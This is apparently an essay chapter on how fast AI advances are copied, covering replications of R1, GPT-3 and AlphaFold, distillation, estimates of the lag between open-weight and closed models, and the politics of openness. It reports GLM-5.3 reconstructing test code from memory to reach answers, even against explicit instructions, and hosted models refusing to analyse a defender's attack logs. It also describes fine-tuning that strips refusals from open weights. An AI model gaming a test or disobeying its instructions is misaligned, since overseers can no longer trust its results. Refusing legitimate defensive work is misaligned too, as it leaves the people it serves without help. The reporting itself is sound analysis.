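The s1 model did better than o1-preview on mathematics but remained far behind it on science. Some of the mathematical gain is also uncertain, because AIME has only 30 questions. Adding "Wait" raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 correct answers to 17. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that most or all of the apparent benefit of longer thinking came from cutting the model off early in the comparison runs.

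Hochlehnert and colleagues retested many such models under equal conditions. When they repeated a test with different random numbers, the scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. Most of the reported gains from extra reinforcement learning on small versions of R1 were no larger than this noise. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model, as s1 did, gave more reliable improvements.

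One reproduction by reinforcement learning did succeed. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) started from the same Alibaba model as one of DeepSeek's own experiments and got better results in a tenth of the training steps. Its developers released the data and code as well as the weights.

DeepSeek withheld its training data and many of its settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the attempts to fill these gaps. DeepSeek had trained one of its smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, on 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, and it scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. Within about three months, a project called Light-R1 scored 73.0% with a model of the same size and about 79,000 examples. Its developers found the problems themselves but used R1 to write the solutions they trained on.

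R1's training process has since become standard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the de facto reference for this kind of reasoning model, and *Ring-Zero* (2026) applies R1-Zero's approach to a model with a trillion parameters.

### A published method without the model: GPT-3

The older case of GPT-3 shows that expensive training can slow copying even when the method is public. OpenAI published a paper on the language model in May 2020 but did not release the weights. According to Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. The first successful replication of GPT-3 itself, by Meta, came after 23 months.

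| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | OPT-175B (Meta) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

Meta's project took only 78 days, about a ninth of the total delay. Cottier thinks the cost of computing power was the main obstacle for most developers, followed by a shortage of people who had trained large models, and that data and ideas were lesser obstacles. Meta also gained from waiting, because newer chips could be up to six times as efficient and other developers had released software for training large models.

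DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the people. In Cottier's view, they lacked the conviction that models like GPT-3 were useful and would improve predictably with size. DeepMind was already paying attention to this, while Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. Publicity about GPT-3 sped up the copying more than anything else did.

Money could partly replace skill. Cottier estimated that replicating GPT-3 with $2 million for computing would have required a team and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had, but that with $10 million, which left room for mistakes, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it. EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, tried to replicate GPT-3 but ended up with a model of 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

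OpenAI also influenced when the copying began. Cottier estimates that it could have published GPT-3 four months earlier, and that DeepMind held back Gopher for nine months. He thinks that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the research behind it, somebody else would have made the same discovery about six months later, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 months.

It is less certain that Meta's model was as good as GPT-3. In a later discussion, Cottier acknowledged that he had missed important evidence on this point. If Meta's model was worse, matching GPT-3 took longer than 23 months.

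### Scientific models: AlphaFold

Copying has been easier for AI models that predict protein shapes. DeepMind let other scientists use AlphaFold 2, but some wanted a version whose training they could also repeat and change. The OpenFold project began in early 2022 to build one, according to Scaling Biotech's *Open source protein models*.

DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without releasing the code at first, and did not allow commercial use. According to MIT News, this started a worldwide race to build a version that companies could use. HelixFold3, a version for non-commercial use, appeared in August. In November, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, which anybody could use. A team of PhD students had built it in four months, starting with DeepMind's approach and adding their own improvements. The MIT Jameel Clinic, where they worked, says Boltz-1 is as accurate as AlphaFold 3.

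An exact reproduction has taken much longer. OpenFold began work on one soon after DeepMind's announcement, and its model was still a preview in November 2025 (Drug Discovery Online, 2025). Despite the team's best efforts, some differences from the original remained, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. One reason is that DeepMind had not specified certain technical settings. A competitor usually needs only a model that performs equally well, so missing details delay it less than they delay a scientist who wants to check the original.

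Even a good copy can be worse at particular tasks. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released Protenix-v1 in 2026. According to Intelligibberish's *ByteDance's Protenix-v1 Beats AlphaFold3* (2026), it performs better than AlphaFold 3 overall but worse at predicting how small molecules bind to proteins, which matters for designing drugs.

Protein models are relatively easy to copy because scientists have spent decades collecting protein structures in public databases, and training one is within a university's budget. The largest language models have no comparable public data, and universities cannot afford to train them.

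### Reusing designs and weights

A design can pass through several organisations before it reaches a leading model, as Kimi K3's method of keeping a running summary of a text did. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, which takes about 500 billion comparisons per layer for a text of a million tokens. A running summary has a fixed size, so the work grows only in proportion to the text's length. Academic researchers introduced an important version, Gated Delta Networks, in late 2024. Moonshot published its own variant in 2025, Alibaba adopted a related design, and by the middle of 2026 the idea was in K3, as Nathan Lambert recounts in his newsletter Interconnects.

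K3 also uses a new way of passing information between layers. Normally, each layer adds its output to a running total in which every layer counts equally. In K3, later layers can draw selectively on earlier ones. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this design needed 20% less training compute to match an ordinary one, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. If the saving carried over to a $100 million training run, a competitor that adopted the design would save $20 million.

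Moonshot published papers and code for both designs, so OpenAI and Anthropic can use them without publishing anything in return. Other followers can use the designs to catch up with Moonshot, but they don't narrow the gap with a closed leader that adopts the same design. This happens in Kokotajlo's model, where the leader takes most of its ideas from public sources.

Developers can also start from someone else's weights. Researchers at American universities built s1 and TinyZero on Alibaba's models. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, acknowledged that it had built its model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor said that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing power used to make the final model, and its own training for the rest. Swift reports that in 2026 Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main website for sharing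 models, used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate an attack on its systems after hosted models refused to analyse the attacker's logs.

These companies get a strong model without paying for pre-training. But they may not learn to pre-train models themselves, so they depend on others to release the next base model. If Moonshot and Alibaba stopped publishing weights, Cursor would keep what it had but need a new supplier or a much larger budget to stay close to the frontier.

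### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer gives a set of questions to a strong model, the teacher, and collects the answers. The developer usually removes answers that fail a check, such as programs that don't run, and then trains its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, and the two models can have completely different designs.

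Companies often use distillation, training a smaller, cheaper "student" model on the outputs of their own larger "teacher" model. This becomes controversial when the teacher belongs to a competitor that forbids it. The teacher's reasoning is especially useful because it shows the student how to reach an answer. A company can therefore make its model less useful as a teacher by hiding the reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. The s1 model could learn from Gemini because Gemini displayed its reasoning at the time.

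Early experiments suggested that distillation was a poor way to catch up. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT. But on tasks that the training examples did not cover well, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They had picked up its confident style but not its knowledge, and the judges had not noticed. Sernau's evidence had the same weakness because it also relied on ratings. Users rated Koala almost as good as ChatGPT, and another AI model rated Vicuna as good as Bard. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should focus on building better base models.

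Developers have since done so, and they also train on better examples. Before s1's training, Qwen2.5-32B could solve a quarter of the AIME problems, so the teacher's solutions could improve skills it already had. Those solutions were long chains of reasoning instead of short chat replies. The gains also meet a stricter standard, because mathematics tests are scored on correct answers, not style. The older finding still holds in part. Without the "Wait" technique, s1 gained 23 percentage points on AIME but fewer than 8 on the science test, which its mostly mathematical examples covered less well.

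### The accusations of 2026

American companies say Chinese competitors have distilled their models on a large scale. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still doing so. That month Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in violation of its terms. Anthropic attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the three companies had targeted Claude's most distinctive abilities, such as programming and using software tools.

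Outsiders can't check these numbers, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model improved. But 3.4 million exchanges would be enough to matter. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to turn ordinary models into good reasoning models, and s1 needed 1,000. The reported number of exchanges for DeepSeek is much smaller, though even 150,000 well-chosen examples could help with a particular skill.

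Similar suspicions about R1 were hard to settle. Media reports in January 2025 said that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek told its paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them deliberately. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure, according to a Nature article that Scientific American republished. But he thought other laboratories' reproductions had shown that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without OpenAI's data.

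Lambert makes a similar argument about Kimi K3. He thinks the model is too good for distillation from American models to explain more than a small part of its quality, and points to Moonshot's improvements in architecture, data and training. He also thinks Chinese companies spend less partly because they concentrate on catching up, while American companies pay to attempt large advances without knowing what will work.

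This seems right for K3's overall strength, because a company must be able to train a very large model before it can teach that model anything. Distillation may still have saved Moonshot months of work on particular skills. Training the same model with and without the disputed data would settle the question, but nobody has published that experiment. If Lambert is right, Moonshot would stay close behind American companies even if they blocked distillation completely.

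### AI agents that reproduce research

Skilled people made all of these copies, and the larger ones took them months. AI agents could reduce that time. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tests how well AI agents can reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. It divides the work into 8,316 small requirements, such as implementing a particular method or obtaining a particular result. The best agent, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1.

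*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce published improvements, which is closer to what a follower needs to do. It uses a public competition to train a small language model, the size of GPT-2, as fast as possible. Participants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three through a series of published improvements. The agent gets the code for one record and has to reproduce the speed-up that led to the next. Sometimes it also gets a hint, which can be as detailed as a short paper explaining the improvement. Even with detailed hints, the agents struggled to reproduce the speed-ups.

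Agents improved quickly after that. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let one work for about two days on the training code for nanochat, his own small language model. It found about 20 changes that together cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, so the agent was finding new improvements. Earlier agents had failed even to reproduce known improvements on a similar task.

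AI may speed up copying even more than invention. METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled on well-specified tasks, and reproducing a published result is usually such a task, because the paper describes the method and gives the number to reach. An agent can keep trying until it reaches that number, but it has no such target when inventing something new. However, if an advance works only in very large models, a follower without the chips can't tell whether its copy is right.

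## How far behind followers have been

Developers have reproduced some AI advances within days, while Meta needed almost two years to replicate GPT-3. These cases differ too much to show how long a lead usually lasts. Researchers estimate the usual lead for language models by comparing the test scores of open-weight models with those of closed ones. Most estimates since 2025 are between three and eight months. The estimates differ partly because researchers use different tests and count the months differently.

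### Counting the months

Researchers usually measure the lag of open-weight models by taking the best one's score, finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and counting the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this method with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

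This measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's level, not how long the follower will take to reach the current frontier. When GLM-5.2 appeared, that frontier was a score of 60, set by Claude Fable 5, the best closed model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls the time since the frontier was at the follower's level the backward-looking gap, and the time the follower will need to catch up the forward-looking gap. The two are equal only if the follower stays the same time behind. If the leader makes an unusually large advance, the forward-looking gap grows at once, but the backward-looking gap may not reflect it for months.

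The result also depends on the day of measurement. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary, describes an analysis by the language-model researcher Sebastian Raschka. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. No better open-weight model had appeared 29 days later, on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day each day until the next good release, then drops, so a lag measured on release day is shorter than the average over the year.

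The lag of open-weight models matters because it shows how soon anyone can download a capability, but it is only a proxy for the lag of followers in general, many of which keep their weights secret. In April 2026 Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155 on an index by the research group Epoch AI, while the best open-weight model that month, Kimi K2.6, scored 152. The nearest follower was therefore closer to the frontier than the open-weight lag would suggest. But some open-weight developers are ahead of large closed ones. In July 2026 Lambert, writing in Interconnects, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, above the best models from Google and Meta.

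Most of the best open-weight models now come from China, so comparing open-weight and closed models is also roughly a comparison of Chinese and American developers. These developers differ in both what they publish and how many chips they have, so the measured lag includes time spent waiting for computing power as well as time spent learning what the leader knows. But a shortage of chips can't explain all of the lag. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centres, yet its Ergo, the best American open-weight model at the end of 2026, was 175 days behind when it came out.

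### The estimates since 2025

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability by finding the values that best predict the models' actual scores. This lets it compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch found that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026, it repeated the analysis for the year so far and found an average lag of four months.

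An analysis posted on an online forum in 2026 compared closed and open-weight models on 17 benchmarks, 8 with private questions and 9 with public ones. The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, passed several thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The most recent gaps were four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

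The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests, using benchmarks from five fields, and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Two months later, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Some estimates rely more on judgement. Lambert thought Kimi K3 had cut the lag to perhaps three to five months, from the six to nine that people had been debating. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model was at least four months behind, and his best guess was six.

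Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It used METR's data on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, but the figure is close to Epoch's.

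| Date | Estimate by | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Combined index, average since 2023 | 3 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tests in five fields | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Combined index, average since January | 4 |
| 2026 | Forum analysis | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| 2026 | Forum analysis | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
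| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall ability | 6 |
| July 2026 | Lambert | Judgement after Kimi K3 | 3–5 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, an older Artificial Analysis index | 3 |

### Why eight points became four months

Epoch's figure of four months looks too short given the gap in scores. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one. OpenAI's best score rose by 9.35 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 13 points a year. scaling01's trend line for OpenAI rises by 14.3 points a year. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, an 8-point gap is a lag of about 6.9 months.

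Epoch AI counts a statistical tie as catching up. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. If an open-weight model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch treats the two as tied.

The estimated lag for Kimi K2.6, for example, depends on how this uncertainty is treated. K2.6 scored 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored in November 2025. On a strict comparison, K2.6 was therefore at least six months behind on 28 May 2026, the last day of Epoch's analysis. If K2.6 is instead treated as tied with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which scored about 154, the first closed model clearly ahead of it would be GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.9 in February 2026. The lag would then be less than four months.

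Epoch says its average would rise from four months to six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher. The rest of the difference is within the margin of error, since Epoch's 90% interval for the gap in scores is 7 to 11 points, or 6 to 9.4 months at 14 points a year.

Six months is the better estimate of how far behind the open-weight models were. A statistical tie means only that the data can't prove a difference. Noisier benchmarks would have produced more ties and a shorter reported lag, even with the same models.

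Epoch's 2025 estimate has the same weakness. It counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after 14 months, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. Epoch also averaged the time open-weight models took to reach each level of the index in 2025, but averaged the lag on each day in 2026. The rise in Epoch's estimate from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that the gap grew.

### One model, several lags

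The choice of test matters even more than the treatment of ties. Three Chinese models from 2026 each have at least two estimates, in months:

| | Artificial Analysis index | Broader comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | 2.2 | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | 3.4 | about 6 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 1.2–1.6 | 4.4–5.3 |

The broader comparison comes from CAISI for the first two models and from scaling01 for Kimi K3, with a preliminary score on Epoch's index. For each model, it gives a lag nearly twice as long or more.

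scaling01 gives a reason. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese developers have caught up fastest in programming. Moonshot's own launch results had a similar slant. Of its 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested long texts or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

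None of these numbers is wrong. A company that wants a cheap model for everyday programming may find that Kimi K3 is six weeks behind the best closed model. But the longer figure is better for judging whether Moonshot could do everything OpenAI can.

Open-weight models have lagged behind the frontier in cybersecurity, an area that governments watch closely. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested open-weight models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the simulated attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On one 32-step attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

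AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, had estimated 5.7 months in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The same page gives a lag of about seven months for a very different skill, understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

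Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the October figure doesn't prove that the gap widened again, though that would make sense. In April 2026, AISI saw one of the largest jumps it had ever recorded, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that the lag it had found, four to seven months, didn't show how soon open-weight models would match those two models.

Kimi K3 did not match them three months later, although Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known browser vulnerabilities into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target program in 20 cases on average,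 and Kimi K3 in none.

### Why the true lag may be longer or shorter

Leading companies don't release everything they have. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, although scaling01 notes that this may not have been the final version. Anthropic announced the model in April and in June released Fable 5, which scores about the same on Epoch's index. A lag measured from Fable 5's release would therefore start 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff began using a model of similar ability. Followers also test their models before release, so only the difference between the two delays distorts the measured lag. scaling01 thinks American companies do more thorough safety testing, which might add a month to the true lag.

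Open-weight developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, which Epoch gives as a probable reason these models do worse on private benchmarks. In the forum analysis, the lag was almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones, and had been rising on both since early 2025.

Familiarity with the test material can help a model even when nobody has deliberately tuned it for the test. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Sometimes this gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 reconstructed code from memory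 even after explicit instructions not to. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code. Memorisation makes scores too high in general, but it shortens the measured lag only if open-weight models benefit more than closed ones.

The lag of eight to ten months on private tests, by contrast, may be somewhat too long. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where unnoticed faults can make a model perform worse. OpenAI had access to some FrontierMath material. Closed models also get more test runs, so one of them is more likely to pass a threshold early by luck. Six to eight months seems a reasonable range for general ability, since it fits Epoch's strict figure and both of CAISI's.

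Distillation, in which a follower trains on a leader's answers, makes the lag harder to interpret. If the follower really learns to do the same work, its score is correct. But its position depends on continued access to the leader's model, and the lag could grow if the leader found a way to prevent distillation. A follower may also learn the tested skills better than the untested ones. Mowshowitz thought distillation from Claude was clearly part of Kimi K3's success but far from all of it, which is close to Lambert's view.

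scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the timing. Since about August to October 2025, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having fewer chips. That would fit large-scale distillation, but it would also fit tuning to the index, or the simple fact that followers know which direction to take. scaling01 compared only the most successful Chinese companies, which makes the difference look larger.

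Finally, models with equal scores aren't necessarily equally useful. Kimi K3's developers tested it at maximum effort, which usually takes many more tokens than Fable 5 uses for a similar task. According to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*, Lambert finds closed models more robust and more generally useful than open-weight models with similar scores.

The size of the best open-weight models is another obstacle. According to Mozilla's report, the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A university with one server is much further behind than Moonshot.

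The followers' models are cheaper to use, however. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For work that an older model can do, a follower's model may be the better choice even though it is months behind.

### The gap that should have closed on 3 December 2026

In June 2026, a chart circulating online appeared to show the lag shrinking to nothing. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended the chart's line of best fit, found that open-weight models would catch up around 3 December, and joked about how readers should prepare.

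On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on Raschka's list, with 337 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 368. It was three months behind, about as far as GLM-5.2 had been in June.

Dborin calculated how far open-weight models lagged on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. On programming, the lag fell from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other measures, it grew moderately. The average lag stayed just under five months throughout, and its line of best fit was almost flat.

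The straight line, extended a few months past zero, would also have put open-weight models well ahead of closed ones, which copying alone could not achieve.

People still make similar forecasts, with later dates. Mozilla calculated that the length of task models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, a lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 doublings (4.4 ÷ 5.5). Open-weight models would gain about 0.075 doublings a month (1 ÷ 3.9 − 1 ÷ 5.5) and catch up in 11 months, around August 2027. scaling01's trend lines cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but don't cross at all on Epoch's index.

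### Closing, steady or widening

How the gap has changed over time depends heavily on a few releases. In July 2023, open-weight models were far behind closed ones. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives Meta's Llama 2 a combined score of 40 on four tests, against 76 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A year later, Epoch rated Meta's Llama 3.1 level with the best closed model, while Raschka's method put it 71 days behind.

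By yaroslavvb's count, the lag then peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. The forum analysis found the smallest gap at almost the same time, in January 2025. Both can be right, because DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3. Using one new training method, the company went from matching a model almost ten months old to matching one that was four months old. A trend line will therefore slope down if it starts with V3 and up if it starts with R1.

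Raschka used the same version of the index for all models, so his figures are the easiest to compare over time. The lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 for R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for K3.1 Pro in November. These figures show no clear trend. Dborin's average is also flat, and the rise in Epoch's is too small to count. The gap seems to be narrowing in CAISI's two estimates and AISI's cybersecurity tests, but widening on the private benchmarks. Overall, the lag has been roughly steady since 2024, with swings of several months around the average.

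If progress speeds up, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. When the frontier rises 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a four-month lag equals about 5 points. When it rises 28 points a year, the same lag equals about 9. Mowshowitz made this point about Kimi K3, writing that the follower was fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now".

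This supports only a limited form of the view that rivals soon copy what works. Followers have reached almost every level of general ability within a year, and often within six months, although the leading companies publish little about their methods. But the lead remains, because by the time followers match one closed model, a better one is on sale. In Interconnects, Lambert describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up".

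The pattern also fits Kokotajlo's corrected argument better than his original one. Secrecy has not produced a lead that grows every year. It may be one reason the lead hasn't disappeared, but these figures can't separate its effect from that of computing power.

If advantages in computing power compounded strongly, the lag should have grown as American companies built far larger data centres. Lambert was surprised that it hadn't, especially from the second half of 2025. But in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he says closed developers could pull away by training their models directly on feedback from users. A follower can't get that feedback from a paper or downloaded weights.

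It is too early to reject the compounding view. METR dated the acceleration at Anthropic only from October 2025, and the backward-looking gap takes time to reflect a leader's advance. scaling01 estimated in July 2026 that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year on Epoch's index, or 18 without Mythos Preview, compared with 14 for Moonshot and 16 for Z.ai. If those rates continued, Anthropic would gain between 2 and 11 points a year on its Chinese followers, and the lag would grow. Moonshot has so far beaten that projection on at least one measure. scaling01 projected that it would match Mythos Preview in late December, but K3.1 Pro had already passed the similar Fable 5 on Raschka's index by early November.

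The figures are least useful for judging whether a small team could win with one missing insight. No open-weight developer has used a new idea to take a clear lead over the closed companies, but all of these models belong to the same family of technology. A team working on a different kind of AI would not appear in the data until it released something.

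## Who gains power when advances are public

Followers have matched most closed models within a year, giving many people access to abilities that only a few companies had at first. Some people call this democratisation and expect it to stop any one company or government from becoming too powerful. But wide access also helps attackers, and people who build on a published model cannot make its developer publish the next one.

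### What "democratic" can mean

AI companies often say they want to democratise AI. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found that the companies mean several different things by this.

Often they mean that many people can use AI. A free chatbot is democratic in this sense even if one company controls it completely. They may also mean that many people can build AI. BigScience, a project that the company Hugging Face coordinated and the French government funded, brought together more than 1,000 volunteers, who spent a year developing BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. In a third sense, AI is democratic if many people have a say over how others develop, release and use it. (Seger and colleagues also discuss sharing the profits, for example through taxes.)

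Wide access to AI and democratic control over it can conflict. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers need an AI tool that designs drugs, but others could use it to find new poisons. Voters might therefore want only licensed researchers to have it, and still want everyone to have the resulting medicines. Their decision would be democratic even though it reduced access. By contrast, a company that publishes a model's weights lets many people use and build on it, but makes the decision alone. Publishing weights does not meet the definition in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which reserves the word "democratic" for AI that collective decisions have shaped or controlled, with some equality among those who take part.

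### The case for wide access

The main political argument for openness is that it stops a small group from keeping the technology to itself. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, who argued when he helped found OpenAI that if everyone had AI powers, no small set of people could have "AI superpower". Even people who never use AI might benefit if its power were spread among many others.

Open weights also let outsiders inspect a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that more researchers can then test it for flaws, although they may not find them. People can adapt an open-weight model to a language that large companies neglect, or run it on their own machines so that they don't have to send private data elsewhere.

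Independence from model providers helped Hugging Face in July 2026, when hosted models refused to analyse the logs of an attack on its systems and it had to use an open-weight model instead. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, explains that the logs contained real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards treated as offensive cyber activity. The case shows that a provider's safeguards can block a defender, but not how often this happens.

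Open-weight models can also do some of the research that used to require a skilled team. Alibaba gave its Qwen3.8-Max a research paper without code. In about five days, the model reproduced all six main results and then found a method that scored 2.7 points higher on a mathematics test, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026). Alibaba published the weights soon afterwards, so in principle anyone can now set the model similar tasks.

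But the model needed chips to run 33 training jobs during those five days. This illustrates why Bostrom qualifies the case for openness. If everyone has the same algorithms, people with more computing power can do more with them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, so a university with 64 can run one installation, while a company with 64,000 can run a thousand.

Bostrom did not think this was necessarily bad. He thought one company was more likely to make a crucial discovery alone than to own most of the world's computing power. Sharing algorithms would therefore shift influence from whoever happened to make the discovery towards those already rich and powerful, including governments. Some people may prefer that to rule by a single laboratory that got lucky, but power would still be far from equal.

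### Misuse and the impossibility of recall

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it further until it complies. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers can also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Some users remove protections by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which ordinary retraining weakened a model's safety behaviour, and standard tests often missed the change.

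When the owner of a hosted model discovers a problem, it can correct the model for everybody or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it. Websites such as Hugging Face can delete the original, which may stop casual users from finding it, but determined users can get a copy elsewhere. Licences are also hard to enforce. Meta banned military use of its open-weight models, but people in China allegedly used them that way, according to Özcan and colleagues.

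Having more independent users is especially dangerous if attack is easier than defence. Bostrom gives the example of an engineered microbe that is cheap to make and very expensive to protect against. Suppose each group able to make it has a 1% chance of releasing it in a given year. The chance of at least one release that year is about 10% with 10 such groups and 87% with 200. This risk was one of his reasons for doubting that a world with many owners of advanced AI would be safe.

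Keeping dangerous skills out of a model from the start may be the most lasting protection. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful material out of the training data can resist later tampering ten times as well as safeguards added after training, though it may also remove useful abilities. Moonshot filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test by 9.5 points. The model still scores 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the gain the model would otherwise have made over its predecessor.

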